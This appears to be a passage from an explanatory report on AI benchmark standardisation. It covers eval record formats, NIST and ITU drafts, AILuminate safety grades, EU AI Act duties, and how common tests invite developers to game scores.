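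The EvalEval Coalition, a research group hosted by Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the University of Edinburgh, has proposed Every Eval Ever, a voluntary common file format for such information. A record lists who ran the test, the model tested, the software and settings used, and the score. It can also include results for individual questions.

A common format would help explain conflicting scores, such as those Anthropic and Meta published for Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench. If both companies had published complete records in the same format, readers could have compared them line by line to see which settings differed. But companies could still leave fields blank, and a record without the harness version or the token limit would leave the difference unexplained.

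NIST is doing similar work on AI documentation as a whole. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) contains draft templates for what organisations publish about their AI. NIST calls the document a "zero draft", an early text that standards bodies can develop further.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Jatin Ganhotra (2026) proposes a stricter rule for coding benchmarks: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under this rule, every score should come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, any unstated requirements in the unit tests, the steps taken against leaks, and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher should also report a separate score for that part.

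Under this rule, a developer that advertised its score on the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro would also have to report how many of those tasks OpenAI judged broken in its audit, and give its score on the rest. Outsiders could not calculate the second score from the audit because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI published its findings without identifying the tasks it had judged broken.

Developers already know about some of these problems. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a note to the model's SWE-bench Pro score saying that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 has a similar footnote. These notes help, but neither states how much memorisation affected the scores, which is what buyers most need to know.

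Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its Expert-SWE benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It didn't disclose how it had chosen or checked the tasks, and it gave no results for competitors' models. An audit trail would help, but buyers would still have to trust the company unless an outsider could inspect the tasks.

Publishing everything would spoil hidden tests and could help people misuse models. ISED therefore recommends different levels of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the model's developer. A trusted body could check hidden questions for errors and publish its findings without revealing the questions. This would address one of the main weaknesses of hidden tests, if the body had enough staff and money.

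### Grades for safety

Most of these efforts leave the choice of questions to the evaluator. AILuminate, which MLCommons launched in December 2024, also standardises the questions and the scoring. It tests how often a chatbot gives an unacceptable reply to prompts about 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. The first version had about 24,000 prompts. Developers could practise on half of them, and MLCommons kept the other half hidden for the official test. A group of specially trained language models judges the replies. Submitting a system is voluntary.

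Each system gets one of five grades. A system is graded "excellent" if it gives unacceptable replies to fewer than 0.1% of prompts, or fewer than 12 in 12,000. The other grades depend on how its rate of unacceptable replies compares with that of a reference system built from openly available models. If the reference system's rate is 2%, a rate of 0.1% to 1% is "very good", 1% to 3% is "good", 3% to 6% is "fair" and anything higher is "poor".

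A buyer can understand such a grade at a glance but can easily read too much into it. If MLCommons chose a safer reference system, a model could fall from "good" to "fair" without having changed. The failure rate applies only to prompts about hazards, which make up a small part of most chatbots' work, so ordinary users would see a different rate. A chatbot that refused every request would also do very well, so a buyer needs a separate measure of usefulness.

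### Laws and formal standards

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, gives benchmarks a legal role without naming any. Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. Under Article 51, the developer of a general-purpose model has extra duties if the model has "high-impact capabilities", which regulators can assess with benchmarks among other tools. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires developers of models with these capabilities to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art.

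These duties are binding, unlike the guidance from NIST and NAAIMES. A voluntary code of practice describes one way for developers to meet them. According to NAAIMES, the code requires model evaluations to have internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility (other people can obtain the same result).

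Researchers at the European Commission's own Joint Research Centre have warned against relying too much on benchmarks. *AI benchmarking* (2025) summarises a review of about 110 studies that gives nine reasons for caution. Many benchmarks don't measure what they claim to, and some don't clearly define what that is. Companies often use benchmarks to impress customers, which discourages thorough self-criticism. The researchers want regulators to rely only on benchmarks that meet certain conditions, including good documentation, clearly defined tasks and regular updating. They expect policymakers to help judge which benchmarks qualify.

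International standards bodies have also begun to cover AI testing. NIST takes its definition of reliability from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a list of terms published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The two bodies have also published ISO/IEC TS 4213, which describes how to measure and report the performance of systems that sort items into categories, and are developing ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI systems. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

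The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, has approved a standard specifically for foundation models. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* describes a sequence of steps, from analysing requirements to publishing results, and a list of qualities to assess, including accuracy, reliability and security. Such a general framework can remind evaluators of things they might forget, but two evaluators could follow it, choose different questions and produce scores that can't be compared.

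Another NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), introduces a method for organisations that want to build their own tests. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on uplift, the extra ability people gain from using AI.

| Document | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
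|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Running and reporting automated benchmarks | Draft; comments closed on 31 March |
| NAAIMES best practice | Automated tests by third-party evaluators | Complete since July |
| NIST AI 300-1 | Templates for public documentation | Draft, published in July |
| NIST AI 200-2 | A method for building customised tests | Draft; comments closed on 6 October |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | Measuring uplift | Draft; comments open until 22 February 2027 |
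| ITU-T F.748.77 | A general framework for foundation models | Approved in December 2025 |

### If everyone uses the same test

A common standard could make benchmark chasing worse. Tuning a model to one test brings a developer little benefit when buyers look at ten different tests, but it could decide who gets the sale when they all look at the same one. ISED warns that overly rigid standardisation could encourage gaming. MMLU and GSM8K were once close to being common tests, and newer models owed much of their lead on them to training for those tests.

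Model rankings can stay accurate when developers all target the same benchmark, if they prepare for it equally hard, as they seem to have done in the ImageNet years. However, today's developers have very different budgets and training data, so their models are unlikely to be equally prepared unless the evaluator prepares them all in the same way.

It is better to standardise the procedure and keep changing the questions. For word problems like the bakery's, a standard could fix how the harness presents each question, how many attempts the model gets, how the scorer finds the answer and how the evaluator calculates the error. The questions could come from a hidden pool and change every few months, so that memorising one set wouldn't help a developer with the next.

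Some programmes already work partly in this way. In NIST's AITE programme, data owners can keep supplying unpublished material for NIST to use in its closed tests. The TEVV-Athlon framework goes further by standardising only the method of designing a test. Its four stages take an organisation from its own goals to a set of tests suited to them. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this with "one-size-fits-all tests". A hospital and a bakery could both use the framework with entirely different questions, so developers would have no common set to train on.

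In the earlier formula, score = A + B, a fixed procedure reduces the part of B that comes from choosing favourable settings, and changing the questions reduces the part that comes from memorising them. Either part can be reduced without reducing the other.

Neither of them prevents a developer from training a model to do well on the procedure itself. If every test used the same answer format and the same language model as a judge, developers could train their models on that format and learn which answers the judge scores highly. New questions of the same type would not expose this, just as they would not have exposed the shallow gains on MuSR. Evaluators would also have to vary the formats and judges, and each variation would make the procedure a little less standard.

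Changing the questions also makes progress harder to track, unless somebody keeps their difficulty the same from year to year. Customised tests make the problem worse, because the hospital's 85% and the bakery's 92% come from different tests and can't be compared directly. Organisations that build their own tests give up the easy comparisons that made benchmarks popular.

Shared procedures can also spread mistakes. The scoring error that Schaeffer and colleagues noticed while working on MATH was in a popular harness, so it could have affected many published scores. But sharing also lets one correction fix the problem for everyone who updates. Evaluators can reduce the risk by occasionally running the same test with a second, independently written harness.

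The hardest problem is that a standard procedure doesn't determine which results a company publishes. A developer could follow NIST's draft on 20 benchmarks and announce only the five on which its model came first. Reuel and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers could report whichever benchmarks they liked without giving a reason. They suggested three remedies: publication by independent bodies, incentives such as government contracts, and reporting rules in AI legislation. Contracts may be the quickest to introduce. A government department that buys AI for thousands of staff has more influence over a company like OpenAI than a bakery chain does, and it could choose the benchmarks itself and reject any bid that left one out.
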